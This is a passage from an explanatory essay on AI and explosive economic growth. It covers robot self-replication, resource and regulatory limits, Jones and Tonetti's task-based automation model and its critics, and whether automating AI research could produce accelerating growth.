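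The estimate of months comes from the return on a single robot. A robot that costs 100,000 dollars and works five times the hours of an employee paid 50,000 dollars a year could earn 250,000 dollars a year, or 225,000 after running costs, and so pay for itself in less than six months. But this return depends on human wages staying at their present level. As the number of robots grew, the price of their work would fall, and the growth rate would come to depend on how quickly robots and factories could reproduce themselves. The factory example is a better guide to that speed, since large factories and power plants now take one to three years to build.

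MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that fruit flies, which have brains and can manipulate objects, can double their total mass in less than a week. Physics therefore allows complex machinery to reproduce very fast, but machines, unlike flies, need refined silicon and building permits. They specify that they mean physical growth, not GDP, because of the Baumol effect.

Self-reproducing machines could also give nanotechnology a larger economic effect than Hanson expected, which was only to make capital cheaper in manufacturing. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe devices that could assemble almost any stable structure atom by atom, perhaps including copies of themselves, and so could make capital cheap in every sector. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between capital and labour, unlimited capital would raise output by about 50 percent. This is far more than Hanson's example suggests, but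 it would be a one-time gain. To make GDP growth jump, nanotechnology would need either a higher elasticity or machines that could also do the remaining human work.

### Land, energy and materials

Machines and factories need land, energy and materials, which an economy can't accumulate without limit. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that buildings and roads cover only 1.5 million of its 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If output needed land and energy in fixed proportion, growth of 30 percent a year could continue for about 16 years before land ran out, or 26 years if energy were the only limit. Other estimates of the energy available are five to ten times higher, but they would add only six to nine years to the energy limit.

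These limits would allow growth to jump to around 30 percent a year, though that rate could not last for centuries, as the rate after the last jump did. They are a much more serious obstacle to the doubling time of a week to a month that Hanson had in mind. If energy use doubled every month along with output, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. Growth at that pace could last only if each unit of output soon needed far less energy, or if industry expanded into space.

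Materials could become scarce sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar panels supplying a hundred times today's energy would need about 20 billion tons of copper, while known and estimated deposits hold 6.6 billion. But they point out that the continental crust contains 132 trillion tons in low concentrations and that better technology may use less copper or a substitute. These solutions are plausible over decades, but opening mines and redesigning equipment might take too long for a very fast-growing economy.

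Trammell and Korinek treat natural resources as a fixed input that earns 5 percent of income, slightly more than resources earn now. If the elasticity of substitution is one, long-run output growth equals TFP growth divided by the resources' share of income. TFP growth of 1 percent a year would therefore support output growth of 20 percent. In an economy where people do the work, the same TFP growth would support output growth of only 1.5 percent, because labour is then the fixed input and earns two thirds of income.

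But the transition could be very slow. If A started at 0.4, with saving of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, growth would begin at about 4 percent and take about 85 years to reach 10 percent. During that time, the high cost of machine workers would hold growth back far more than the resource limit would. If the elasticity were below one, resources would become a bottleneck, and their share of income would rise as machines multiplied, much as oil's share did in the 1970s. Their share has not clearly risen so far.

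The time needed to build factories may also limit growth. China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for long periods and by about 15 percent in its best years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider another doubling of that rate feasible with AI helping to build the capital, and think physical limits are unlikely to prevent growth of 30 percent a year.

### Regulation

Governments could limit the training of large AI systems, restrict the data developers use, or require people to supervise AI in places such as courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu think such rules could delay rapid growth but are unlikely to prevent it. The economic and military rewards for using AI would be enormous, and as training became cheaper, enforcing a ban would require ever closer surveillance. They point out that England tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating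 and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers evaded the rules from the 1780s to the 1840s, and the government eventually repealed them.

Hanson similarly predicted in IEEE Spectrum that a ban on cheap robots would only create a huge black market unless it was harshly enforced worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a single country could defeat the restrictions of all the others. If a country with 1 percent of the world's industry doubled it every two and a half years while industry elsewhere grew by 2 percent a year, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in about 18 years.

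These replies are convincing for factories and software, which can move to wherever the law allows them, but much weaker for services that people buy where they live. A patient can import a cheap scanner, but a hospital must follow local law on who may read the scan or perform the operation. The English case concerns the spread of technology to other countries, so it is little help in judging rules on domestic use. If many countries required human workers in medicine, law, teaching and government, those services could become weak links even though machines could provide them.

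## How much of human work must AI cover before growth jumps?

In the models above, the fastest growth starts once machines do all or nearly all of the work. In practice, machines take over tasks gradually, so the timing of a jump depends on the tasks that people still do. Machines may become able to do many of these tasks at about the same time, or each task may be harder to automate than the last.

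### Hanson's plateau

In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson describes a landscape of tasks in which height represents people's advantage over machines, so gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on the high ground. Machines do the tasks under water, and people and machines are equally good at those on the shoreline. The water rises as machines become cheaper or more capable.

Machines take over human work faster when many tasks become worth automating at about the same machine price. Suppose people do 100 tasks and machines become 5 percent cheaper every year. If each task requires machines to be 5 percent cheaper than the one before, people lose one task a year and lose the last one after a century. If 60 of the tasks require nearly the same price, machines take over all 60 within a year or two of taking over the first of them.

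Hanson expects a plateau of this kind because he expects the cheapest smart machines to be copies of human brains, which would be worth using for most jobs once they were worth using for one. A wide plateau is less certain with AI that learns from data, since it may lack a person's breadth. People might also keep some jobs after machines take over most work, since rich people may still want human servants and entertainers.

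### How the task model works

Hanson doesn't try to measure the landscape. Jones and Tonetti do, with a model that has a large number of tasks instead of the two groups used in the earlier tables. People and machines are perfect substitutes within each task:

output of a task = (machine productivity × machines used) + (worker productivity × workers used)

Firms use AI or human labor, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.3, so a shortage of any one task limits total output.

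In this model, the benefit of automating a task comes after the switch, as the machine improves faster than the worker it replaced. Suppose a clerk processes a file for 10 dollars and the cost of doing it by machine has just fallen to 10 dollars. Switching saves the firm nothing at first, but if the machine improves 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the clerk, it will do the job for half the clerk's cost in about 19 years.

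Productivity growth then has two parts:

growth of TFP = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people's own improvement at their tasks and every other source of growth. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was −0.1 percent a year, that capital's share was 0.35, and that machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these give the observed TFP growth of about 1.2 percent a year, almost all of it from machines improving faster than people.

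Jones and Tonetti assume that the list of tasks never changes. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In the model, each method is a new procedure for an old task. This assumption keeps the model manageable but excludes new kinds of work.

### Measuring past automation with ChatGPT

National statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry, such as fitting a car's windscreen. Each task had to be one that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. They then had the tool estimate what fraction of each task was automated at dates about a decade apart, and averaged the estimates.

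By this measure, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The share of tasks left to people therefore shrank by about 1.7 percent a year. In recent years the automated share has been around half in retail and more than 85 percent in computer manufacturing.

The calculation also depends on which tasks machines take over first. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tend to be the tasks with the highest labour costs. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that chess and long calculations are hard for people but easy for machines, while the reverse is true of walking and seeing.

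They can then work out what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 percent, and further improvements to the machines would have added hardly anything. TFP growth would have been 1.0 percentage point a year lower, the 87 percent loss mentioned earlier. Output per person has grown about 2 percent a year, so this fits a summary of a February 2026 talk by Jones and Tonetti, which attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

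The result changes a great deal with the assumptions. All the figures below are minimums.

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people (points a year) | TFP growth lost without new automation (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3 and ChatGPT's automation rate | 3.6 | 87 |
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57 |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134 |
| σ = 0.3 and half of ChatGPT's rate | 0.1 | not reported |

A loss of more than 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is more worrying because if ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' measured lead almost disappears, and the accounting no longer shows that automation drove most of past growth. Automation could still have done so, because the true lead could be larger than the minimum.

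In the January version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. The March version still has no margins of error for ChatGPT's estimates, although they plan to repeat the queries many times to produce some. In the printed prompt for the car industry, they even ask ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, which is evidently left over from the agriculture prompt. The broad claim that growth required machines to take on new tasks is plausible without these numbers, but the 87 percent figure deserves little confidence.

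### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and so pays for more research. Ideas also get harder to find, so doubling research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 26 percent, almost the same effect as in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation.

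They run the model with two different speeds of progress:

| | AI continues past patterns | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in output per person | 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | over 6 percent by 2030, nearly 10 percent by 2040 |
| Income compared with steady growth | 13 percent higher in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

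The computer scenario is better read as an estimate of how long a growth explosion would take than as a timetable. Even if all machines began to improve as fast as computers have, the explosion would take about 40 years, because people would still be doing some of the essential tasks until then. The scenario's dates should not be taken literally, because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice what the American economy has achieved since.

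In the slow scenario, part of the modest rise in growth comes from an assumption unrelated to AI. The historical accounting leaves an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6 percent a year, and Jones and Tonetti assume that this drag gradually fades to zero.

These results are from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, which warns that the numbers may change. They have already changed several times. In the January version, which used σ = 0.5, income was 19 percent above trend after forty years, compared with 13 percent in the March version. In Jones's May slides, the highest growth rate marked on the computer path was 13.0 percent, up from 9.6 percent in March.

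The elasticity also seems to have fallen again. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the Journal of Economic Perspectives, summarises an essay by Jones in that journal's summer issue. In one of the essay's examples, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of all economic inputs, and GDP rises by 19 percent. The March paper has nearly the same gain from automating only a third of inputs. The formula for unlimited automation gives 19 percent for half of inputs if σ is 0.2, the value that one of Jones's critics also attributes to the paper.

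### Why the slow scenario could still end in an explosion

The long-run outcome depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti summarise this in a number, Φ (phi). If output rises by 1 percent, the extra research, automation and investment that it pays for eventually raise output per person by Φ percent. Below one, each round of gains is smaller than the last and growth settles at a steady rate:

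growth per person = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

Above one, growth keeps accelerating. The formula applies when the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

In the slow scenario Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent a year, output per person would eventually grow by 19 percent a year, though reaching that rate would take far longer than a century. In the computer scenario Φ is 2.06, so growth explodes.

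A value so close to one makes the long-run forecast very sensitive to its assumptions. Jones and Tonetti approximate Φ using the automation rate and σ. Halving the automation rate in that approximation, with everything else unchanged, lowers Φ to about 0.57 and eventual growth to 1.3 percent a year. Raising σ to 0.5 instead increases Φ to 1.3, which makes growth explosive. The forecast for the next few decades is much more stable. In the January version, output was only 4 percent above trend by 2040, even though growth eventually became explosive in some cases.

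### How many tasks can people keep?

We can also use the model to estimate roughly how much work AI must cover. Suppose machines become so productive that they no longer limit output, and everyone moves to the tasks only people can do. We can then calculate the maximum rise in output in three steps.

1. People's combined output depends on how many tasks they must spread their time across. If h is the share of tasks left to them, it is proportional to (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)).
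2. Today, machines are also scarce, which holds output below this level by a factor of (labour share)^(σ/(1−σ)).
3. The ratio of new to old output is therefore

(0.19/h)^(1/(1−σ)) × (1/0.58)^(σ/(1−σ))

since people had 19 percent of tasks and 58 percent of income in 2023.

The table uses σ = 0.3. Its second column comes from the curve that Jones and Tonetti fitted to past automation. It shows how much more cost-effective machines must become, compared with people, before they take over that many tasks. The last column shows how long output per person could grow by 10 percent a year before reaching the ceiling. It assumes, as Jones and Tonetti do, that people also improve by 0.5 percent a year at their own tasks.

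| Tasks left to people (percent) | Improvement needed in machines | Ceiling on output | Longest possible period of 10 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (as in 2023) | none | 1.3 times | 3 years |
| 10 | 9 times | 3.2 times | 13 years |
| 5 | 100 times | 8.5 times | 24 years |
| 3 | 600 times | 18 times | 32 years |
| 1 | 27,000 times | 85 times | 49 years |

Growth of 10 percent a year for a generation would require machines to do about 97 percent of all tasks, or 95 percent if the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5. The shares needed in practice would be higher, because machines' output would never be unlimited and many people would be bad at the jobs that remained. These figures are consistent with Jones's view that the vast majority of weak links must be automated before growth jumps.

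If people always had to do even 3 percent of tasks, the fast growth in the simulations would eventually end, and growth would fall to 0.5 percent a year, the pace at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti suggest some tasks that may need people for at least several decades, including comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. But in the slow scenario, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether machines eventually do 97 percent of tasks or all of them.

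The second column shows that this model differs greatly from Hanson's picture, since the land keeps getting steeper and has no plateau. Going from 81 to 90 percent automation takes a ninefold improvement in machines, and going from 95 to 99 percent takes a further improvement of more than 250 times. But Jones and Tonetti fitted the curve to only four dates, when machines did between 33 and 81 percent of tasks. The slope above 81 percent is an extrapolation, and they acknowledge that past data may not show what happens to the last tasks.

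### AI that can think but not do physical work

An AI system could match people at all computer work and still be unable to do physical work such as fixing a pipe. Unlimited progress in cognitive work alone would raise output by 19 to 78 percent under the earlier formulas at σ = 0.3, depending on how many of the freed workers found other jobs.

The effect of σ depends on the size of the improvement. The table shows the gain in output when cognitive work is a third of all costs and the supply of everything else stays the same.

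| Amount of cognitive work done | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 14 percent | 20 percent | 24 percent |
| Rises tenfold | 19 percent | 43 percent | 80 percent |
| Rises without limit | 19 percent | 50 percent | 238 percent |

The three values of σ give fairly similar results for the first doubling. At σ = 0.3, that doubling brings three quarters of the maximum possible gain, and after it more thinking adds very little without more workers, machines and materials. At σ = 0.75, most of the gain is still to come. People who expect the gains from cheap intelligence to level off quickly and people who expect it to multiply output may therefore agree about the early effects of AI and disagree only about how well thinking can replace physical work in the long run.

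Substitution may be greater over decades than over a few years. For example, a company could design products that need less assembly, or a clinic could replace some visits with remote monitoring. But thinking can't replace all physical inputs. Conversable Economist points out that AI won't create more land or natural resources, and adds that organisations and political systems may adapt slowly.

Even with generous assumptions, cognitive AI alone would not cause a lasting jump in growth. If it automated half of the tasks that people still do, they would be left with about 10 percent of all tasks. According to the earlier table, output could then rise about threefold, enough for some 13 years of growth at 10 percent a year. This would change people's lives enormously, but it would still be a level effect.

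AI that can do only cognitive work might not stay limited to it for long, though. In the more optimistic of the two scenarios in Jones's slides, billions of virtual research assistants help invent better chips and robots, which then take over physical work. This might happen quickly if the main obstacle is research, but it would take much longer if the obstacle is the time needed to build and test hardware.

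### Does the slow result follow from assuming slow automation?

Dominic Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI", since a growth economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. He considers it a reasonable way to measure the past but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to be different.

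One of Coey's objections is that new ideas in the model improve every task in a fixed pattern, while real inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks. Jones notes in his slides that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns, which supports the premise. As machines took over more tasks, the reward for automating the remaining ones would grow. But inventors have always had a reason to replace the most expensive workers, so the historical automation rate already includes much of this effect. Coey's objection is strongest if AI makes inventors better at acting on this incentive, or if the rewards become far larger than ever before.

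He also suggests adding "digital workers", which firms could accumulate by investing in AI. The model already allows machines to replace people completely in any task, so adding digital workers would change little if they became useful one task at a time, but a great deal if the same digital worker could do most of the remaining tasks, as on Hanson's plateau.

Coey also suggests that people and machines could do the bottleneck tasks together. An electrician with a good AI assistant might rewire a house in half the time, even if no robot could do it alone. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. If AI raised it to 3 percent, growth would settle at 3 percent in the case where some tasks always need people, well above the 0.5 percent in the simulation but not far above today's rate.

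More broadly, Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti estimate the model from decades of data in which modern AI hardly appears. The computer scenario in the version they released 18 days later partly addresses this by letting machines improve much faster than in the past, but it keeps the same steep curve for the last tasks. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them, and he doesn't estimate how his own would affect growth.

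Peter McCluskey, who heard Jones speak and writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. He attributes nearly all of the difference to disagreement about when robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person. He expects this around 2030, and reads Jones's slow scenario as implying the 2040s or later.

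McCluskey argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems that could do only one task gave way to systems that apply what they learn from one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. McCluskey cites the rapid increase that the research organisation METR has measured in the length of tasks AI can complete, and claims that the same pattern will extend to physical work. He thinks robots now mainly need more computing power, more data and fairly ordinary hardware engineering.

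His forecast has machines going from 81 percent of tasks in 2023 to 99 percent in 2030. For that to happen, people would have to lose about 34 percent of their remaining tasks every year, around 20 times the historical rate. That is possible on a plateau, and the historical average doesn't rule it out. But most of the progress he cites is in cognitive work, and the part of his argument with the least evidence is that this progress will extend to physical work.

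McCluskey is right that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks stops mattering once people no longer do any essential task. Growth would then be limited by things like energy. He accepts that machines may never take over some work, such as dementia care or sport, but thinks the economy can expand without it. This may be true of factories and power stations, but it is less convincing for GDP, which includes care and entertainment. Those services would take up a growing share of spending as everything else became cheap.

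The economists mainly reply that impressive machines have often taken a long time to replace people. Jones cites self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Conversable Economist adds that few people in 1970, if told how cheap computing would become, would have predicted that the economy would keep growing at 2 percent.

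These examples show that automating part of a job can leave people essential to the rest of it. They are weaker evidence about a machine that could learn the rest of the job too, since neither image-reading software nor the computers of 1970 could do that. Jones treats the two simulations as extremes and expects something in between. He also thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even if the change takes thirty years instead of five.

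## Could automating research alone produce a growth jump?

Research makes up only a few percent of GDP, so it is a small sector in Hanson's sense. But unlike a loaf of bread, which only one household can eat, a battery design can be used by every carmaker at once and is still usable the next year. Inventors are also paid only part of what their ideas are worth to others. The earlier tables value a sector by what buyers pay for its product, so they may understate how much speeding up research could raise growth.

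Even so, more research does not by itself make growth permanently faster, because research effort has diminishing returns. By Bloom and colleagues' estimate, doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by about 25 percent. The table applies this estimate to an economy where TFP grows by 0.8 percent a year, all of it from research. In this scenario, AI multiplies research effort overnight, after which effort grows at its old pace.

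| | Research effort rises tenfold | Research effort rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth at the start (percent a year) | 8 | 80 |
| After 10 years | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| After 20 years | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| After 50 years | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Eventual gain in TFP | 2.1 times | 4.4 times |

The starting growth rates are not credible, since firms need years to adopt new ideas. Even at those rates, growth fades within two decades, and a hundredfold increase in research effort eventually yields hardly faster growth than a tenfold one. Both increases raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. For growth to stay high, research effort has to keep growing much faster than it used to, which is possible if research produces more researchers. AI research might do this, because better AI can itself do research.

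### How much growth comes from research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI will raise growth mainly by doing ordinary work. They accept that a technology used only to automate research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. From a base of 2 percent, that could count as a growth jump if it lasted. But they argue that the same technology would be worth much more in the rest of the economy.

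Erdil and Barnett start from the growth of American labour productivity (output per hour of work), which was about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. Extra capital accounts for roughly half of it and total factor productivity (TFP) for about 0.8 points. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 points to research funded by private firms. Public money funds about a quarter of all research, but the results may spread more widely, and they credit it with another 0.2 points, based on estimates by Fieldhouse and Mertens. Together, private and public research account for 0.4 points, or half of TFP growth and a fifth of labour productivity growth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest of TFP growth.

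This estimate partly supports Hanson's remark that most small innovative gains come from builders and users instead of research labs. It puts the share from builders and users at about half.

Erdil and Barnett also compare how much output rises when each input rises by 1 percent. A 1 percent rise in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, which they think is around five times the effect of a 1 percent rise in research. Even if research caused all TFP growth, as Bloom and colleagues assume, its effect would be only 0.3 percent. The United States also spends less on research than on other inputs. It spends about 5 trillion dollars a year on capital investment and 1 trillion on private research, and about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

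The estimate of a fifth is probably too low. In the Solow model, better technology also leads firms to add capital, so each point of TFP growth eventually adds about 1.5 points to the growth of output per worker. Research would then account for 0.6 of the 1.9 points, or nearly a third. The official figures may also miss some of the benefits that one firm's research brings to others. Erdil and Barnett accept this possibility but doubt that research explains most TFP growth, since productivity varies between places and periods for many other reasons.

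Their comparison of labour with research is also less decisive than it looks, because a 1 percent increase in all labour takes 20 times as many workers as a 1 percent increase in research labour. Suppose there were enough AI workers to double the research workforce, along with its equipment. In ordinary jobs, they would increase labour by 5 percent and output by about 3 percent. In research, they would eventually raise output by 9 to 23 percent, depending on which of the two figures for research is right. This advantage would shrink as research expanded, and once the research workforce had grown four- to tenfold, an additional AI worker would add more to output in an ordinary job than in research.

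AI workers would be worth more to society in research while they are scarce, and in ordinary work once they are abundant. Firms would move them to ordinary work before that point, because firms don't earn the spillovers from research.

### Will AI take over research before other work?

Research would never be automated alone if AI could do it only after learning to do most other jobs, which is roughly what Erdil and Barnett expect. They took the 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning is enough for only six, such as writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They then had the language model GPT-4.5 classify the tasks in 12 research occupations, and again found that much of the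 work requires physical presence or involves long, complicated projects on a computer.

These are guesses about tasks, and the line between "abstract reasoning" and other computer work has moved since early 2025, as AI systems have learned to use software and carry out longer projects. The guesses about physical work have stayed more accurate. For example, biologists still need someone to prepare their samples.

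AI research needs no samples, however. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, argues that this research may be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. AI companies know it better than any other job and have records of how their staff do it. The first company to automate it would gain a large advantage over its rivals. AI researchers are also expensive, so replacing them pays even if AI workers cost a lot to run. Few laws require a human to do the job.

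The companies' self-reported figures suggest that this has begun. The table combines those reported by Chan and colleagues with others from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | From a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August 2026 |
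| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | How often its AI makes better research decisions than human researchers | From 50 percent for 2025 models to 64 percent in April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Productivity gain reported by staff | About fourfold in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing power spent on running AI that writes code | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

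OpenAI and Google also say that their staff use AI in almost all technical work. The companies have an interest in looking advanced, and several of these measures are easy to misread. Writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, especially when AI writes long programs. The share of work that AI completes is more informative, but the gain also depends on how easily some research tasks can substitute for others. Suppose AI did 26 percent of research work at no cost and researchers moved to the remaining tasks. Research output would rise by 35 percent if tasks had to be done in fixed proportions, and by 83 percent if the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5.

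Another reply to Erdil and Barnett is strategic and doesn't dispute their economics. A government that wanted power more than consumption might assign its best AI to chip design, cyber operations and weapons research, even if the public would gain more from cheaper services. This could decide which country leads, but it affects the chance of a growth jump only indirectly, by giving governments a reason to fund research that private firms would not find profitable.

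### When does research feed on itself?

AI research can speed up further AI research, and this feedback can either be strong enough to make growth accelerate or fade. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition that determines which happens. The model has several fields of research, each of which can help the others, and an economy that pays for them.

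Each field has a number β (unrelated to Erdil and Besiroglu's β) that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When a field's technology doubles, its research effort must grow by a factor of 2^β to keep up the same rate of progress. Doubling research effort once eventually doubles the technology 1/β times.

| Field | β | Effort needed to keep up the pace after technology doubles | Doublings of technology per doubling of effort |
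|---|---|---|---|
| Software for AI | about 1 | 2 times | 1 |
| Computer hardware | 0.2 | 1.15 times | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 8.6 times | 0.32 |

The simplified condition below reproduces the paper's thresholds. It follows from tracing the growth in the number of AI workers around the loop.

1. The number of AI workers that an economy can run depends on the efficiency of its software, the quality of its chips and its spending on chips. Suppose this number grows by x percent a year.
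2. If AI does a share a of the tasks in a field of research, effort in that field grows by a × x percent a year. This supports technological progress of a × x ÷ β percent.
3. Output grows 1.5 times as fast as general technology once other capital has caught up. If AI also does a share of the tasks in producing goods and services, output grows by a further a × x percent. Spending on chips grows in line with output.
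4. Progress in software, progress in hardware and growth in spending on chips together give the growth in AI workers that the loop can support. If the total exceeds x, growth accelerates.

Dividing everything by x gives the condition

a(software) ÷ β(software) + a(hardware) ÷ β(hardware) + 1.5 × a(general research) ÷ β(general research) + a(production) > 1

The software and hardware terms make up the technological feedback loop, and the other two terms make up the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more AI workers.

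| Tasks that AI does | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|
| All general research, nothing else | 0.5 |
| All software research, nothing else | 1.0 |
| 20 percent of hardware research, nothing else | 1.0 |
| 13 percent of tasks everywhere | 1.0 |
| All software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere | 1.3 |

Automating general research alone never reaches the threshold, even when AI does all of it. Automating software research alone reaches the threshold only when AI does all of it, and even then does not cross it. With hardware research, automating more than about 20 percent is enough. The last row corresponds to a simulation by Davidson and colleagues in which growth explodes within six years.

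These results depend most on hardware. If β for hardware were 1 instead of 0.2, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13 percent to 29 percent. The value is low because computer chips have historically improved enormously relative to the research effort put into them. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts from the same figure of about five doublings of chip technology per doubling of inputs. It adjusts this to about four to account for AI supplying only the thinking, better chips bringing extra capability, and the easiest improvements running out. It lowers the figure further because experts warn that the current approach to chips is nearing fundamental limits, but still estimates that it will be comfortably above one.

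For software, small differences in β matter because β = 1 is the threshold. Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, lists estimates of how many doublings each doubling of effort produces for several kinds of software.

| Kind of software | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
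| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Software for solving logical problems | 3.5 |

Its preferred estimate for AI software is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It puts the probability that research would keep accelerating after full automation at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent for software and chip design together, and 90 percent if robots also build the chips. These are rough judgements that leave out regulation. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 and calculate that, if nothing else slowed it down, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Davidson is an author of both this paper and the growth model, so the agreement between them is not independent evidence.

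### Bottlenecks within research

The thresholds of 13 and 20 percent assume no bottlenecks, because the baseline model has an elasticity of substitution of one between AI and human tasks. Enough AI labour in 13 percent of research tasks can then make up for any shortage of people in the other 87 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the past. Computers have long done the calculations, simulations and data analysis in most sciences, and their number and power have grown with software, chips and spending, just as in the model. They probably began doing more than 13 percent of research tasks some time ago, at least in chip design. Erdil and Barnett point out that automating such parts of research has brought only marginal benefits, as one would expect if research tasks are complements.

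The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the task model in the previous section) emphasises bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) compares his argument to the Baumol effect, with the steps that are hardest to improve determining how fast the whole field advances.

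The table shows how the share of tasks and productivity interact when bottlenecks are as strong as possible, meaning that every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportion. It assumes that staff can move between tasks.

| Share of research tasks that AI performs | AI is 10 times as productive as people | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.8 times the research output | 2.0 | 2 |
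| 90 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with fixed numbers of researchers and chips. When AI performs half the tasks, making it more efficient soon stops helping because people still have to do the rest, but when it performs 99 percent, a shortage of AI labour limits research instead. AI therefore has to improve in both capability and efficiency. More capable AI can take over more tasks, which raises the limit that people impose, and more efficient AI supplies the labour for those tasks by letting the same chips run more copies.

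The table also shows why the answer varies between fields. A cancer drug has to go through trials in patients, which take years however well AI designs the molecule. If design takes two years and trials take eight, making design a hundred times faster shortens the project from ten years to about eight. Software faces less of this delay because most tests run on a computer.

With bottlenecks, automating a fixed share of tasks short of 100 percent cannot keep growth accelerating. But Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. A simple calculation for software research shows roughly how fast that would have to be.

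1. Suppose AI labour is plentiful, so the tasks left to people limit research. If h is the share of tasks left to them, research effort is proportional to (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)), as in the task model of the previous section.
2. Suppose a doubling of research effort yields 1.5 doublings of software efficiency, near the middle of the range that Chan and colleagues cite. Keeping up the pace after efficiency doubles then takes 59 percent more effort.
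3. For progress to accelerate, people must lose enough tasks during each doubling of efficiency to raise research effort by more than 59 percent. They must lose at least 21 percent of their remaining tasks if σ is 0.5, or 28 percent if it is 0.3.

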